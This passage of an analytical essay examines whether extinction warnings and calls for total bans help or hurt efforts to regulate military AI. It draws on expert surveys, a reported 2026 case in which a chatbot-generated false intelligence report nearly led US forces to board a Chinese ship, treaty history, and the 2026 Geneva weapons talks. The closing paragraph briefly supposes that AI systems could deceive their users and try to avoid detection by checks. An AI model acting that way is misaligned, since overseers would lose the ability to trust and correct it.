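- The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.
- About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, and these people were both very familiar with the concepts and much more worried than everyone else. They may account for a good part of the correlation.
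- People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so concern may lead to knowledge rather than the other way round.

Field also had participants read a short text, usually a warning about advanced technology, and found no significant change in their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds, but the result suggests that explaining the terms would not quickly lead the two sides to agree.

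The written answers are the most useful part of the survey for the debate on military AI. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the belief that AI will destroy humanity, and another the belief that catastrophe is impossible. A third named the belief that the danger comes from rogue AI rather than from harms that build up slowly, and gave autonomous weapons leading to "more military confrontation" as an example of such harms. This expert was worried about both catastrophe and present military uses, and describing the debate as doomsayers against realists leaves out people who hold both concerns.

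A larger survey suggests that such combinations are common. Bao and colleagues questioned 2,352 AI scientists and sorted them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits, using latent profile analysis, a method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results alongside those of a public survey:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
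| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Bao and colleagues found that the largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, so most of the field can't be divided into enthusiasts and doomsayers. Their study is better evidence than Field's about whether researchers form opposing camps, because it grouped people rather than statements. However, its response rate was about 8 per cent, so non-response bias could have affected the share of scientists in each group.

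Ambivalent scientists can hold extreme views. A person who thinks AI might cure most diseases and might also kill everyone sees high risks and high benefits, and many staff at AI companies probably think something like this. Bao and colleagues' finding shows that many scientists have reasons to listen to both sides, but not that they would agree on rules for weapons, which the study's categories do not cover.

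### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had used AI to produce it. Lillis and Cohen reported the episode on CNN on 18 September, citing unnamed sources. Four of them said the military had made plans to intercept the ship, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

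The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to examine the ship's cargo manifest (Raw Story, *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'*, 2026). The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after someone examined the report and found the identification was wrong. The fullest retelling of CNN's account is Brittiney V's *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026).

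The second use of AI may have been as dangerous as the first. An officer might question a chatbot's guess, but has much less reason to question a document formatted like vetted intelligence. This seems to be a case of what Shanahan had warned about, leaders not knowing that AI has shaped their information. As in the false alarm of 1980, people believed false information and began to act on it.

It is harder to say how close the United States came to war. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes the operation accurately, but the better-known phrase, that the report "almost started a war", came from a single unnamed source. Brittiney V wrote in a headline that the United States almost "struck" the ship, although the plan was to board it. China might have responded to a boarding by protesting, seizing a ship in return, or using force.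 Biddle goes furthest, describing a possible path to extinction that would have required a fight over the ship, a wider war, and then a nuclear exchange that nobody survived.

Biddle also argues that talk of extinction overshadowed the incident. The timing fits, since CNN published its report ten days after Coxon's resignation, when extinction was already widely covered in the news. The political proposals Biddle mentions also concern AI development rather than the Pentagon. One would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, and another, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would halt development.

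Raw Story published its version of the story within about an hour of CNN's report, and other outlets followed. To show that extinction talk displaced the story, someone would have to count the coverage and estimate how much the story would have received in a quieter month. Secrecy could also explain why the story was short-lived. The Pentagon did not comment, and nobody published the ship's name or actual cargo, so reporters had little to follow up.

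Biddle also used a comparison with extinction to draw attention to a military accident. If this worked, fear of extinction helped people notice a present military danger.

### What strong demands can achieve

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its "radical flank". A radical flank can help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole movement look unreasonable. *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (Haines, 1984) found that moderate US civil rights organisations received more outside money as radical groups became more active in the 1960s. Donors may have been rewarding moderation, although the riots of those years could have raised donations by themselves.

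Experiments can separate these explanations better. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) described activist groups in the animal rights and climate movements to 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a radical one. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from a radical agenda.

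The research is therefore less encouraging for campaigners on military AI than it first appears. People who predict extinction or demand a total ban have a radical agenda, but they usually use conventional tactics such as articles, petitions and speeches. In these experiments, a radical agenda did not make moderates more popular. The participants were also members of the public, who had no weapons programme to protect.

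Earlier weapons treaties are a closer comparison. In 1992 a group of organisations began a campaign for a total ban on anti-personnel landmines. Four years later, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states restrict particular weapons, agreed only to limit their use. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a ban treaty in December 1997. Similarly, most of the world's governments agreed to ban cluster munitions in 2008 after talks in the CCW had stalled.

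The landmine campaign's strong demand produced a ban that many countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China accepted only the weaker limits that a milder demand produced under the CCW. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five European states that border Russia left the ban. Which approach is better for autonomous weapons depends on whether the main danger comes from the major military powers, as it does in a war that could turn nuclear.

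An absolute ban can pass by consensus. In 1995 the CCW's members prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. This suggests that a ban's chances depend less on how sweeping it is than on how much the major powers would have to give up.

Strong demands also seem to have helped put autonomous weapons on the agenda. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013 with a call for a pre-emptive ban, and that November the CCW's members agreed to discuss the subject. Between those dates, a UN expert called for a pause in developing such weapons, so the campaign was not the only influence. Agreeing to discuss the weapons has proved easier than agreeing to ban them, and the discussions have now lasted more than a decade.

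### How the Geneva text lost its force

In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters halfway through the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST describes these states more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating binding rules. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its 128 members.

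Consensus meant that this majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed over the week:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Possibly "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol" |
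| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The members adopted the last version. A group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

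Officials and campaigners disagreed about how much the agreement to hold more talks had achieved. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass was either half full or half empty. Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year. Both have a point. The experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but any member can still block a binding result.

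Neither extreme beliefs about catastrophe nor the demand for a total ban explains the outcome. The United States and Russia objected to binding rules, but neither argued that extinction warnings had made such rules impossible to discuss. Supporters of a treaty had already retreated a long way from a total ban. About a dozen states had backed a one-year deadline, which should have made the 2028 proposal look moderate, but Russia still objected to the word "negotiate". According to Løvold, Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

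Much of this account comes from people who wanted a treaty. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group, and the decisive meetings took place behind closed doors. His headline blames both countries, but the objections he describes in detail from the last night were Russia's. On 20 November, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) likewise named Russia among the countries "dragging their feet". There is fairly good evidence that a firm refusal combined with a veto stalled the talks, but weaker evidence on how far the United States was responsible.

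No study appears to have measured whether extreme positions changed the result of a negotiation on military AI. This would be difficult to measure because nobody can repeat the Geneva conference without the extinction warnings or the campaign for a ban. The experiments on radical flanks and existential-risk stories measured public opinion, and the surveys by Field and by Bao and colleagues measured expert opinion. Diplomats act on instructions from their governments, so changing a diplomat's opinion might not change the diplomat's vote.

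### Agreement on narrower questions

Governments have found it easier to agree that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of such decisions. In May 2024 a US official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November, both governments announced that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision.

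The two main rivals in AI reached this narrow agreement when people were already arguing publicly about extinction. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Their warnings evidently did not prevent the agreement and may have encouraged it, though there is no direct evidence of that.

The agreement was easy to reach partly because it required so little. Neither leader wanted to hand the decision to a machine, and neither had to give up a weapon or accept inspections. The agreement also does nothing about false reports like the one about the Chinese ship, where people made every decision. An agreement on that problem would have to cover how officers check AI-assisted intelligence, which governments would find harder to discuss because those procedures are secret.

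In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) try to describe a middle position on AI in general. They think AI will be transformative and keep improving quickly, but that people and institutions will determine how fast it changes the world. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will end in superintelligence, and they favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

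Applied to armed forces, this view would direct attention to training, checking and responsibility, all of which failed for a while in the Chinese ship case. People who disagree about extinction could support improving these for different reasons. Someone like Hubinger might want better checks because AI systems could deceive their users, and someone like Guerrero-Saade because the systems make mistakes. They would probably still disagree about how much the checks could achieve, since a procedure that catches a chatbot's error might not catch a system trying to avoid detection.
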